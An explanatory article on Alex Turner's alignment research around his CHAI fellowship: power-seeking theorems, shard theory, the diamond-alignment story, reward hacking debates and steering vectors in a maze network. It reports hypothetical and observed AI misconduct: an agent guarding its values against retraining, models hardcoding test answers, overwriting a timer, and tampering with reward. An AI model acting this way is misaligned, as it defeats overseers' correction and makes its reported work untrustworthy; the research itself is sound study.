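# Alex Turner's postdoctoral research at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, 2022–2023

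## The fellowship, its funding and the move to Google DeepMind

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to. From 2022 to 2023 he held a postdoctoral fellowship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research centre that the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded at the University of California, Berkeley. He joined CHAI after a PhD at Oregon State University and left for Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory.

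In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, the view that people and trained networks act from many learned, situation-dependent influences rather than one fixed goal. In 2023 he turned to experiments, first on a network trained to solve mazes and then on language models. These experiments helped make steering vectors a common technique. Researchers add a vector to the numbers a network computes internally as it runs, which changes its behaviour without retraining it.

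Much of this work concerns reinforcement learning. A system acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the system to make rewarded actions more likely. Researchers call the trained network a policy. It takes in what the agent observes, such as a picture of a maze, and outputs a probability for each possible action. In between, the network computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which differ from one input to the next. Its weights are the stored numbers that training adjusts, and they normally stay fixed after training. A finished policy also normally runs without any reward, which leaves open what, if anything, it has learned to pursue.

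### The PhD

Turner's first research subject was side effects. He hoped that penalising a cleaning robot for doing anything drastic would be easier than specifying everything it should care about. Earlier work had measured how drastic an action was by how much it changed the state of the world. On his research page, Turner describes measuring instead how much an action changes an agent's ability to get what it wants, since a bomb that goes off in an empty desert changes the world but matters to nobody. His method, attainable utility preservation, generates a range of random objectives and penalises the AI for changing its ability to achieve them. Small grid-world tests covered both gains in ability, as when an agent disables its own off-switch, and losses, as when it pushes a crate irretrievably into a corner. A 2020 paper applied the method to a larger and more chaotic game, in which the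 agent earned reward for destroying red dots and spared the fragile green patterns nearby without being told to.

The other half of the PhD asked why so many different goals call for the same intermediate steps. Staying alive, for instance, helps with nearly anything an animal might want. Turner wanted a proof, and began by defining the power of a state *s*:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

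R is a reward function drawn at random. V* is the total reward that the best possible policy would collect from *s* onwards, with the reward at each successive step multiplied by a further factor of γ, and E is the average over all the draws. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward the agent gets for being in *s*, and the fraction in front turns the total into a per-step average. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever then has power 1/2. If it can choose between two such dead ends, it has power 2/3, the average of the better of two random numbers, and with three dead ends it has 3/4. More options are therefore valuable on average, even before the goal is specified. At a fork with one dead end on the left and two on the right, an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward should go right under two thirds of reward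 functions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted in 2021, proves more generally that, given certain symmetries in the environment, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have those symmetries. However, the theorem concerns optimal policies and doesn't guarantee that training produces one, a limitation Turner later stressed.

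### What CHAI worked on, and what Turner asked

CHAI's established approach when Turner arrived was to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and have to learn it from them. Its main formal tool is the assistance game, in which a robot works towards a human's objective without being told what the objective is. CHAI's *Our People* credits Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a PhD student there, and his advisers with formally describing such a problem in 2016 and with the "off-switch game" a year later. They showed that a robot is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is unsure how much good its action will do.

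Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 to the human and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Going ahead is worth 0.2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 if the human can correctly judge the plan and will switch the robot off when it is bad, so the robot does better to wait. A robot certain that its plan is good expects to gain nothing by waiting. In its progress report of May 2022, CHAI (2022) listed extensions to people who are unsure of their own preferences or who give noisy, partial rewards, along with first attempts at assistance games with real people. It also noted that having many humans and many machines complicates the problem.

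In his CHAI profile, Turner instead asked how reward schedules, learning algorithms and environments together produce particular circuits inside a policy. His example was a network trained to play the video game Pac-Man with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and rewarded for changes in the score. He wanted to know whether it would acquire something like "IF near ghost, THEN move away". He also wanted to understand the same process in humans, since they are the only generally intelligent agents anyone has seen.

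The two programmes are compatible. In an assistance game, the designer assumes that the robot is uncertain about the objective and works out what a rational robot would then do. Turner was asking what training actually produces in a network, whatever the designer intended. Someone could accept the whole off-switch argument and still not know how to train a network that is uncertain in the required way.

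### When it happened

Turner began his PhD in the autumn of 2016 and interned at CHAI from 2018, when he also began researching side effects. In a retrospective on the PhD, he recalls deciding that he would rather be expelled than miss that first internship, and finding a new adviser who would let him work on AI safety. He began the power-seeking work in autumn 2019. He dates the start of shard theory to February 2022, while he was still a doctoral student, and the end of both PhD projects to that June.

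CHAI lists Turner as a research fellow for "2022 - 2023", but neither CHAI nor Turner gives the months. In the retrospective he wrote on leaving Oregon in 2022, he expected to start "soon". CHAI was already describing him as a postdoc at the centre in a news item of 14 October, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), so he probably started between early summer and the middle of October. The fellowship ended some time in 2023, presumably no later than November, when he joined Google DeepMind.

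*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* appeared at NeurIPS 2022, after Turner had finished his PhD, but it belongs to his doctoral work, and he had already counted it among the achievements of his doctorate. The paper extends his earlier theorems from optimal policies to a much broader class of decision-making.

### Who paid, and what belongs to CHAI

Much of the money came from outside Berkeley. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker in the effective altruism movement, had given Turner $30,000 in 2020 for the power-seeking work and another $30,000 in 2021 for the work on side effects. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the fund's payout report for January 2022 to April 2023, lists three more grants for the fellowship and what followed. The fund's next report, by Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, adds two that went to other recipients.

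| Decision | Amount | Recipient | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $31,500 | Turner | Twelve-month supplement to his CHAI fellowship stipend |
| March 2023 | $115,411 | Turner and his team | Understanding and controlling the internal decision-influences of a policy network |
| April 2023 | $220,000 | Turner | A year's full-time stipend for shard theory and for interpretability in reinforcement learning |
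| May 2023 to March 2024 | $40,000 | Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, through the non-profit FAR AI | Turning the maze and language-model results into academic papers |
| October 2023 | $30,000 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity | Operational support for Team Shard, Turner's research group |

The fund had approved the $220,000 grant but not yet paid it when Bergal and colleagues wrote. They quote the fund's reserves as of 3 July 2023, so the money was still outstanding that summer. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which the same grantmakers run, dates the award to 1 January 2023, which looks like a placeholder for the year. It also credits the grant with one finished paper, so Turner presumably received at least some of the money. But he had a salaried job by November, and neither fund has published how much of the year's stipend he drew.

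Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who assessed the grant, disagreed with the direction of most of Turner's research. He had been "pretty unexcited" about the power-seeking theorems and was not much keener on shard theory, but he still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years. Turner kept producing more insight than Habryka had expected from approaches he thought fruitless, and Habryka wanted to reward work that showed him to be at least partly wrong. He regretted the theorems' overly formal presentation, which had led people to overestimate what they proved. He liked steering vectors better, as an obvious thing to try that might help. His assessment is only one funder's judgement, but because he had no stake in the theory, it is some evidence of the work's quality, though hardly evidence that the theory is true.

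The grant records are a poor guide to how much of this work was CHAI's, because they give different affiliations for Turner. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's write-up of the $220,000 grant describes him as an independent researcher, while one of the fund's grant lists places him at Oregon State, which he had left by then. CHAI lists him as its own fellow in both 2022 and 2023. These records may all cover the same months and differ only because different people filled in the forms.

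CHAI gave Turner a position and a fellowship stipend, which the 2022 grant topped up, and publicised shard theory under its own name. CHAI may also have contributed to his turn to experiments. Turner recalls that Andrew Critch, a research scientist there, persuaded him that arguing on the internet achieves little and that he should first do something other people couldn't do and explain the theory afterwards. Shard theory predates the fellowship, however, and in the autumn of 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund also granted Logan Smith $40,000 and David Udell $100,000 to work on it. Many of Turner's collaborators in 2023 came through MATS, a mentorship programme in AI safety, and the fund paid his team directly. Neither CHAI nor the fund describes the maze or language-model experiments as a CHAI project. The steering-vector research is therefore better described as work Turner did around the time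 of his CHAI fellowship than as CHAI's research.

### Google DeepMind and the resignation

At Google DeepMind, Turner was a research scientist on the scalable alignment team in the San Francisco Bay Area, and he continued to mentor Team Shard through MATS. Between November 2024 and September 2025, he worked with colleagues on consistency training, which teaches a language model to respond to a prompt containing an irrelevant cue as it would without the cue. The cue might be the user's opinion or text added around a request to defeat the model's safety training. The training can target either the model's outputs or its activations, and both versions made models such as Gemini 2.5 Flash more robust.

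Turner left Google DeepMind on 9 June 2026 over a contract that gave the Pentagon use of Google's AI. He explained his decision in July in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, objecting that the contract contained no binding restriction on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, although the laboratory had pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. He had drafted 25 pages of alternative contract language and oversight rules and sent them to the chief executive, Demis Hassabis, who passed them to senior policy staff. Junior staff looked at the draft, but the senior staff never replied to him. He had also organised a petition asking Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, to oppose such a deal, and he says more than 250 of the laboratory's employees signed it.

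Turner also criticised Russell, his former director. He wrote that Russell had agreed on stage to push the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI towards a statement supporting AI companies against government coercion, and that no statement followed. Russell does not appear to have replied publicly. Turner has not joined another AI company, and MATS's *Team Shard* now lists him as an independent researcher.

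## Arguments about how training forms values

Shard theory grew out of a question that Quintin Pope, a fellow PhD student at Oregon State, brought to Turner in early 2022. Pope asked why neuroscientists, who understand the brain's reward circuits, show no great wish to wirehead, which means stimulating those circuits directly.

Evolution can't have produced an aversion to wireheading specifically. Our ancestors did have psychoactive drugs, but Pope found it hard to believe that an aversion to drugs would carry over so reliably to something so different. If something else keeps neuroscientists from stimulating their own reward circuits with an electrode, AI developers would like to know what it is, since they want systems that understand their own reward without tampering with it.

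In a retrospective written just before his fellowship, Turner gave this line of thinking about a 5 per cent chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment. He had noticed himself holding back because optimism didn't seem sceptical enough. He decided to publicize the idea anyway, though he thought there was about a 95 per cent chance that he would end up looking a little silly.

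### Reward is not the optimization target

Turner published the first main argument, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, on 25 July 2022, around the time the fellowship began. A standard textbook describes reinforcement learning as learning to act "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal", and many alignment researchers inferred that a smart enough trained agent would want reward. Turner calls such an agent a reward optimizer. If it can either get reward without completing the task or complete the task without reward, it reliably chooses the reward.

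His case rests on what reward does during training. In the simplest policy-gradient method, which adjusts the policy directly after each action, the change to the weights θ is

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the policy's probability of taking action *a* in situation *s*, and ∇ log π is the direction in weight space that raises the logarithm of that probability fastest. R is the reward, and α is the learning rate, which scales each step.

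Suppose a policy chooses between two actions, left and right, and consists of one score for each. It converts the scores to probabilities by raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total. Both scores start at 0, so both probabilities are 0.5. The agent goes left and receives a reward of 1. The gradient is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the left score and −0.5 for the right. With a learning rate of 1, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and the probability of going left rises to about 0.73. A reward of 2 would have raised it to about 0.88, and a reward of 0 would have left it at 0.5.

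Reward enters the formula only as a multiplier. Doubling it has the same effect as doubling the learning rate, so Turner compares reward to a learning rate set separately for each data point. The policy in the example contains only two scores, neither of which represents reward, so no amount of training can make reward its goal.

Turner argues that training won't necessarily make a larger network care about reward, even though it could represent reward. For example, when someone eats pizza with friends and the taste triggers reward, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as "the pizza shop is nearby" or "it'll be fun to hang out". It would strengthen "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if the person had been thinking that. Likewise, a robot that gets reward for binning trash mostly learns to recognize trash and pick it up. If it later works out that a button controls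 its reward, it can also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons instead of collecting trash, which gives a robot that cares about trash a reason not to press it.

Textbook theorems guarantee that some algorithms converge on the policy that collects the most reward. Value iteration, for instance, keeps a table of how good each state is and repeatedly passes value back to the states that lead there. If drugs on the other side of the world are rewarding enough, their value eventually passes back to the state where the agent is in its living room, and the agent sets off to get them. But no real agent meets the conditions for this guarantee, which include trying every action, because doing so even once would soon kill it.

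In December 2022, during the fellowship, the alignment researcher Lawrence Chan made a different argument. He argued that training favours agents that score highly, and that fewer things correlate perfectly with reward as tasks become more varied, so agents that aim at reward itself should beat agents that aim at an imperfect proxy. Turner had already answered a simple version of this argument. He noted that evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that care mainly about it, and that if the goal is the only red object in every training maze, selecting for reward selects equally for reaching red things.

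In the comments on Chan's appraisal, Turner added that agents often fail to maximize reward even in training. For example, if a glitch gave AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing system, a million points for 300 precise actions in a row, the system would almost certainly never stumble on the sequence, so training would not reinforce it. He thought there was a roughly 2 to 5 per cent chance that agents would decide primarily on the basis of something very close to reward, but about a 60 per cent chance that they would value reward at least somewhat for its own sake.

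Turner is right that selection alone doesn't determine which of several equally rewarded goals an agent acquires. But Chan argued that variety breaks those ties. The glitch example doesn't refute this, because an agent can care about its score without finding every way to raise it. Chan thought reward-seeking behaviour was quite likely by default, though far from inevitable.

Turner later qualified the essay. In November 2022 he withdrew its suggestion that reward only strengthens computations the network already has. In September 2023 he specified that it was about policy-gradient methods without a built-in model of the environment, such as PPO. He had always accepted that AIXI, a theoretical agent that searches for the most rewarding plan, would seize control of its reward.

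### Second thoughts about the PhD

The argument undercut Turner's own power-seeking theorems, which concern the policies that are optimal for most reward functions. Those theorems predict how trained agents will behave only if training on a reward function produces an agent that optimizes it. At the fork where two thirds of reward functions favour going right, an agent that happens to go left first and gets some reward there becomes more likely to go left again, even if going right would have earned more. The share of trained agents that go right may therefore differ from two thirds.

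The mathematics still holds, and in October 2024 Turner was still proud of the 281 theorems in his thesis. But he wrote that the papers implicitly treat reward as the agent's goal. He added that he sometimes fantasizes about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* so that it stops misleading people about what reinforcement learning will produce.

By mid-2022, Turner was also calling attainable utility preservation, his method for limiting side effects, pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI). Two years later, he found the worry about a cleaning robot smashing vases quaint, because a robot running on a language model might break a vase through incompetence but was unlikely to misunderstand what "clean the room" meant. He thought the method might still help teach AI agents to check with someone before doing anything drastic, unless simply asking them to check was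 enough.

### The shard theory of human values

Pope and Turner published their own account of how people form values, *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, on 4 September 2022, possibly before Turner started at CHAI. They assume that most of the brain's circuits start out more or less random and are learned rather than inherited. In their account, the brain builds a model of the world by learning to predict its own sensory input. It also does reinforcement learning, using crude, genetically specified reward circuits, such as one that responds to sugar.

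They define a shard of value as "contextually activated computations which are downstream of similar historical reinforcement events". Their main example is a baby who tastes juice. The sugar triggers reward, which strengthens whatever the baby had just done, such as grabbing a pouch in front of it. According to *Shard Theory – is it true for humans?* (2024), the baby then learns that it also helps to move around to find the pouch and to model where it might be. By then the baby's world model includes juice, and the juice-shard steers towards juice itself, not towards reward.

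The baby also acquires other shards, perhaps one for being near adults, but it can only do one thing at a time. Pope and Turner describe the shards as bidding for plans. When the juice-shard is active, it does whatever has made juice-getting plans more likely in the past, such as bringing a memory of juice to mind, and it needn't do any planning itself. One reader pointed out that neuroscientists describe the lamprey's brain in much the same way, with regions submitting competing bids to flee, mate or feed and a central structure picking the strongest. The *Shard Theory* page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted most of this debate, suggests that sophisticated shards may also negotiate with each other, which might explain akrasia, or acting against one's better judgement.

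One of the theory's informal predictions is that people should care more about a friend they can see than about one they can't, since they mostly learned to care about people while in their company. The theory also offers an answer to Pope's question. By the time people learn that the brain has reward circuits, they already care about friends or dogs or their work. They can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring about these things, so their existing values give them a reason not to do it.

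On 20 October 2022, during the fellowship, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller challenged the assumption that the brain learns its values from scratch. He argued that many human values are highly heritable, which is hard to reconcile with that assumption. Turner had given his reasons for it in a post of 7 July, written around the end of his PhD. He argued that genes can't easily target a concept like death, just as researchers can't easily scan a trained network and find its concept of a tree. Each brain learns the concept of death for itself and probably stores it in a different place, so genes can't simply attach fear to it.

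Turner responded to the evidence from heritability by pointing out that mathematical ability is heritable too, although presumably no gene encodes algebra. Genes could affect how fast particular brain regions learn, or how their neurons first connect. This is a fair reply, because heritability measures how far genetic differences account for differences between people, not the mechanism involved. But the theory was meant to be useful for AI, and if such genetic settings matter a great deal, copying the human pattern of rewards might not give an AI anything like human values.

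### The diamond proposal

Turner published a test case, *A Shot at the Diamond-Alignment Problem*, on 6 October 2022, almost certainly after he had started at CHAI. It is a story about training an AI that makes a great many diamonds. With diamonds as the goal, the trainer doesn't have to decide what people really value. The AI kills everyone, but this doesn't count as a failure for the purposes of the story.

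Training starts with a large network that has learned to predict many kinds of data and so already has a concept of a diamond. The network next learns to imitate people moving around in a simulation, some of whom approach diamonds because they want them. The trainers then put it in control of a robot and reward it for approaching diamonds. They also swap in other objects and penalize it for approaching those, so that it doesn't just learn to like shiny things. The network knows nothing yet about its own training, so it can't fake the behavior the trainers want in order to protect some other goal. Turner expects the easiest change for training to make is something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it".

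The tasks then get harder, from walking to simulated chess to real mazes, always with a diamond at the end. Shards for winning games or gaining power grow as well, but the diamond-shard grows in every task. The trainers also offer gambles, rewarding the agent for choosing a 50 per cent chance of five diamonds, an average of 2.5, over a guaranteed two, so the agent learns to care about quantity.

Eventually the agent can predict its own shards, much as a person might know that walking past a bag of pretzels will make them want pretzels. It sees that further training could weaken its interest in diamonds and so lead to fewer diamonds, and it takes precautions, such as restoring an earlier copy of itself if its values drift. Finally the shards reach a compromise that Turner calls a values handshake. For example, a shard for looking at diamonds might make the agent stop to admire the ones nearby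 and miss a chance to acquire 100 more. Collecting the 100 first and admiring the others later is better for both this shard and the shard for acquiring diamonds. By settling many such conflicts, the agent ends up with one stable set of preferences that places a high value on diamonds.

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied on 13 October. He doubted that rewarding a robot for reaching diamonds would make it generally intelligent, and thought that any training that did would also give it goals unrelated to diamonds. Turner answered that his curriculum already included demanding tasks, and that he didn't mind if the agent valued other things too. Soares also expected the agent to value things close to the intended goal, such as glitter or being near diamonds. Turner agreed that this was one of the most likely ways for the plan to fail, but thought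 it was a research question that fairly simple measures might well solve.

Soares and Turner disagreed most about reflection. Soares pointed out that people care more about those in front of them, and that someone who notices this could decide to care about distant people more or about nearby people less. He added that the strongest desire doesn't always win, since a person may greatly enjoy mocking a rival group, feel slightly uneasy about it, and on reflection side with the unease. Turner replied that an agent that decides mainly by what leads to diamonds will reject any new values that lead to fewer diamonds.

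That holds only if the diamond-shard controls the agent's reflection, and being the most reinforced shard doesn't guarantee that it will. The shards most closely tied to planning may have more influence, and those could be about power or knowledge. Turner accepted that the question needed much more work, including a mathematical theory of how values form coalitions.

Soares still objected that MIRI's original problem was to build something that definitely maximizes diamonds, as a way of learning how to aim a mind at any target. Turner had said from the start that he wasn't attempting this, because he considered a pure maximizer unnatural and extremely hard to train.

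### What is a shard, exactly?

Chan's appraisal of 19 December 2022 was the most systematic. He sympathized with much of the theory and admired its ambition, but had reservations about each of the nine theses he found in it.

| Thesis | Chan's view |
|---|---|
| Agents consist of shards | Wants more detailed models of agents, but doubts that shards are the right unit |
| Shards care about concepts in the agent's world model | Agrees that smart agents have world models |
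| Shards bid for plans in ways that reinforcement has shaped | Agrees that reinforcement shapes an agent's internals, but finds the bidding unspecified |
| The reward function is a poor guide to what an agent pursues | Thinks it a decent first approximation, as Newton's mechanics is to Einstein's |
| Shards that act strategically will seize power | Expects agents to become more coherent, though shards may merge instead |
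| Values depend heavily on the order of experiences and little on the network's architecture | Accepts the first part to some degree and is unsure of the second |
| Trainers can reliably shape final values through the reward schedule | Possible in principle, probably hard in practice |
| Goal misgeneralization, where a system competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations, needs no separate solution | Likes the approach, but still finds it useful to treat the problem separately |
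| The theory describes human values well | Leaves this to neuroscientists and psychologists, but doesn't recognize his own experience in it |

Evidence supported some of his doubts. Small networks that learn a type of clock arithmetic do it by combining waves of different frequencies. One architecture used three to five main frequencies and another used up to 50, which counts against the idea that architecture hardly matters. Four networks that differed only in their random starting weights settled on different frequencies. If trainers can't predict which frequencies a toy network will use, they will struggle to predict the values of a large one. But all the networks learned to add, and two agents might similarly share a value while implementing it differently.

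Chan's most basic complaint was that he didn't know how to find a shard in a network, or in himself. In *Operationalizing the definition of a shard* (2025), Jacob Drori proposed defining shards by recording how each step of reinforcement learning changes a network's weights, then training a sparse autoencoder on the records. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each item of data from a few patterns in a large set. Drori would call each pattern a shard, and would count reinforcement events as similar if the autoencoder used the same pattern to rebuild their records.

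The records would need a vast amount of memory, and the autoencoder might be too big to train. Drori suggests starting with a small part of the network, and cites a 2025 finding that reinforcement learning changes relatively few of a language model's weights. He reports no experiment, so nobody knows whether the patterns would behave like shards, for example by becoming active in the situations that formed them.

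The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised another objection some time after the maze experiments of early 2023. He wrote that shard theorists were so determined to rebut the picture of a rational agent with a single goal that they ignored the most interesting question, which is how rational agents emerge from collections of shards. Unless it addressed that question, the theory seemed to him to restate what many machine-learning researchers already assumed, that networks are bundles of heuristics.

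Turner replied that those researchers usually have shallow statistical rules in mind, whereas he and Pope meant heuristics that interlock and gradually build up intelligence. He cited the diamond story as one attempt to answer Ngo's question, and said he had burned out before getting past the introductory material. Ngo's objection therefore largely stands. The values handshake describes how shards might come to act as one agent, but Turner never derived the conditions under which they would.

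### Do language models pursue reward?

By 2025, language models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing in the answers a test expected instead of solving the problem. People call this reward hacking, and many asked Turner whether it refuted his essay. In a 2025 reply, Turner argued that the term covers both gaming the specification, where an AI finds an unintended way to score well, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. His essay had been about AIs that pursue reward, and he considered nearly all the observed cheating to be specification gaming.

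The best evidence Turner cites is *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence against a strong urge to tamper, but much weaker evidence about whether a model chooses ordinary actions because they will score well. Turner accepts that nobody can reliably test for this. Even a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" might be speaking loosely, imitating what it has read about AIs, or using reward as a means to something else.

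The two kinds of behaviour can also be hard to tell apart. One reader recalled an AI that was told to make a program run faster and instead overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. The timer was part of how the AI was scored, so this looks like tampering, but it may also have been an easy way of following the instruction.

Turner later withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that an agent hasn't learned about reward early in training, so thoughts of reward can't be among the first that training strengthens. But language models learn about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins, and many also learn the stereotype that smart AIs seek it. He therefore considers reward-seeking more likely than he used to, but still predicts that it won't arise spontaneously.

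To disprove Turner's prediction, a published result must show a system choosing reward over completing the task more than 70 per cent of the time, across varied situations and after standard training. The system must also try to influence the reward signal. Turner's 2022 definition of a reward optimizer required only that a system choose reward over the task. A model that reliably preferred a passing grade to a working program, but never tried to influence the grader, would therefore meet the old definition but wouldn't count against the new prediction.

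### From argument to experiment

In October 2024, Turner still judged shard theory "broadly correct", but wished he had called it the "shard frame" and stated its claims as separate propositions, which would have been easier to criticize. He found it harder to think about what a chatbot's shards might be than about those of a person or a maze-solving network. He still hoped to supervise work on a formal version of the theory.

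In November 2022, a reader objected to the name "shard theory" because a theory should make claims that evidence could refute. Turner conceded that "theory" may have been a mistake, but he offered an informal prediction about an agent trained in mazes whose exit is red and always somewhere in the right half. He predicted that the agent would learn both to go right and to go to red things, rather than learn a single goal of reaching the exit. In new mazes, it would competently do whichever the situation triggers.

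At the end of 2022, some months into the fellowship, Turner switched from theory to experiments. AI was moving quickly and he wanted a concrete effect on it. He was also tired of arguing on LessWrong, where some people told him that everyone already knew his points and then, as he saw it, showed that they hadn't understood them. He hadn't yet confirmed that real networks learn several situation-dependent goals, so more theory seemed less important. He was following Critch's advice to get results first and explain the theory afterwards.

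## Experiments on a maze-solving network

Turner's team ran its first experiments on an existing network. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained it to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations. In their maze game, a mouse starts in the bottom-left corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a piece of cheese.

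At first, Langosco and colleagues put the cheese in the top-right corner of every training maze, so going to the cheese and going to the corner earned the same reward. When they moved the cheese, the mouse went to the corner instead. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a larger top-right region during training made the mouse more likely to find it in new mazes, but the mouse still used location as a guide until the region was quite large. In a similar game about collecting a coin, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem.

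Turner's team mostly studied a network trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. The network has 3.5 million weights and no memory, and it receives an image of the whole maze at every step. By the end of training, it reached the cheese nearly every time. The set-up is similar to the red-exit maze in Turner's November 2022 prediction.

Turner proposed and supervised the project. Two MATS scholars, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer, did much of the work. Mini built a maze editor and mapped the mouse's preferred move at every square, and Grietzer did the statistics. Monte MacDiarmid helped with the code. Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek later helped turn the results into a paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023). The paper gives a Berkeley email address for Turner.

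### Forecasts and behaviour

Team members recorded forecasts throughout the project to guard against hindsight bias. Before releasing any results, Turner invited readers to make their own in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* (2023). Three readers put the probability that the network had a single goal at 10 per cent or less, while one put it at 80 per cent. Another, who had already talked to the team, guessed that the mouse would head for the top right unless the cheese was within about five squares. One reader was 90 per cent confident that the mouse would be more likely to take cheese closer to the corner, which turned out to be the strongest effect.

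Before the project began, Turner proposed testing whether the straight-line distance to the cheese would affect the mouse's behaviour even when the path length stayed the same. If an agent only optimises for getting reward soon, its behaviour should depend only on the number of steps, since it can't walk through walls. Turner expected visual closeness to matter as well, because shards should be most active in situations like those that reinforced them, and in training the cheese was usually close by when the mouse turned towards it.

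Mini and colleagues ran the mouse once in each of 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 in which the cheese was outside the 5×5 region and the path to it branched off from the path to the corner, at a fork they call a decision square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these mazes, so a prediction that it always would is right that often. A logistic regression, which estimates a probability from several measurements, used three distances to predict the outcome and was right 82.4 per cent of the time. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances was greater.

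| Distance | Accuracy if the regression leaves it out |
|---|---|
| Straight line from the cheese to the top-right square | 75.9% |
| Steps from the decision square to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Straight line from the decision square to the cheese | 81.7% |

The number of steps almost certainly matters, because the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese when the team lengthened the path and kept the straight-line distances the same. The evidence for Turner's own prediction, that straight-line distance also matters, is weaker. The two distances from the decision square are closely correlated (0.886), which makes their effects hard to separate. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, leaving straight-line distance out of the regression did not reduce its accuracy. The team also ran the regression on 13 networks with different training regions, using about 550 mazes for each, and the effect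 of straight-line distance vanished in three and reversed in one. The mouse's choices clearly depend on the situation, but it is doubtful that they depend on straight-line distance, the effect that would best distinguish shard theory from ordinary reward-seeking.

### The cheese vector

The team's first attempt to change the mouse's behaviour was an idea of Turner's. About halfway through the network is a layer with 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the picture of the maze, which makes 32,768 activations in all. The team ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the mouse at its starting square both times, and recorded this layer's activations, A. The cheese vector is the difference:

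v = A(maze, cheese, start) − A(maze, no cheese, start)

At every later step in that maze, the team replaced the layer's activations with

A′ = A + α × v

and let the rest of the network run as usual. Setting α to −1 subtracts the vector. Turner gives a toy example with only two activations. If they are (1, 3) with cheese and (0, 2) without, the vector is (1, 1). If the mouse later reaches a square where they would normally be (0, 0), subtracting the vector makes them (−1, −1).

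At the starting square, the subtraction restores the activations of the maze without cheese. This isn't guaranteed elsewhere, because the activations also depend on where the mouse is, but the method usually worked anyway. Across 100 mazes, the median probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03, and the mouse mostly went towards the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the mouse's movements incoherent, so the vector wasn't just disrupting the network. However, adding the cheese vector instead of subtracting it didn't make the mouse more likely to go to the cheese.

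Grietzer suggested that subtracting the vector stops the network from detecting the cheese. If the network already detects the cheese well, a stronger signal might make no difference. This would also explain why a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of the same position. In some mazes, subtracting the vector has the same effect as removing the cheese, but in a few it doesn't, so the explanation is incomplete.

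Turner put the chance at 80 per cent that the technique would work on at least seven of the 14 other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. It worked on 13, though the result was ambiguous for one that rarely went for cheese. The remaining network had only ever found cheese in the corner square and never went out of its way for it.

### The top-right vector

One of Turner's teammates objected that if the technique were so powerful, they should have found more than one vector. Turner had already looked for others and failed. His next idea worked on the first try, which he had thought 30 per cent likely.

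Grietzer had noticed that the mouse is more strongly drawn to the top right when a path leads all the way to the extreme corner of the picture. Turner therefore opened such a path in a maze, left the cheese where it was, and again compared the activations with the mouse at the start:

v = A(maze with path to corner, cheese, start) − A(original maze, cheese, start)

The main text of the paper has this subtraction the other way round, but its appendix and Turner's own account both give this order.

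The team added the vector at the same layer as before, with α = 1. In tests on 100 mazes, this made the mouse more likely to choose the path to the top right. In some mazes where it would normally have stopped short, it now went all the way to the corner. Subtracting the vector had no effect, which Turner couldn't explain. In one maze the mouse still moved sensibly with ten times the vector, but not with twenty. A vector taken from one maze often worked in others, although a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the middle of a larger one. Adding this vector while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

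### Redirecting the mouse with one activation

Grietzer looked through the channels that the cheese vector changed and found that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. He and Turner found ten more channels that visibly followed the cheese around the maze.

To check what these 11 channels do, the team replaced the channels' activations with those from a different maze. In tests on 200 mazes, this changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision square 40 per cent of the time if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11 per cent if it was in the same place. The channels therefore seem to affect the mouse mainly by tracking the cheese, though not only in that way.

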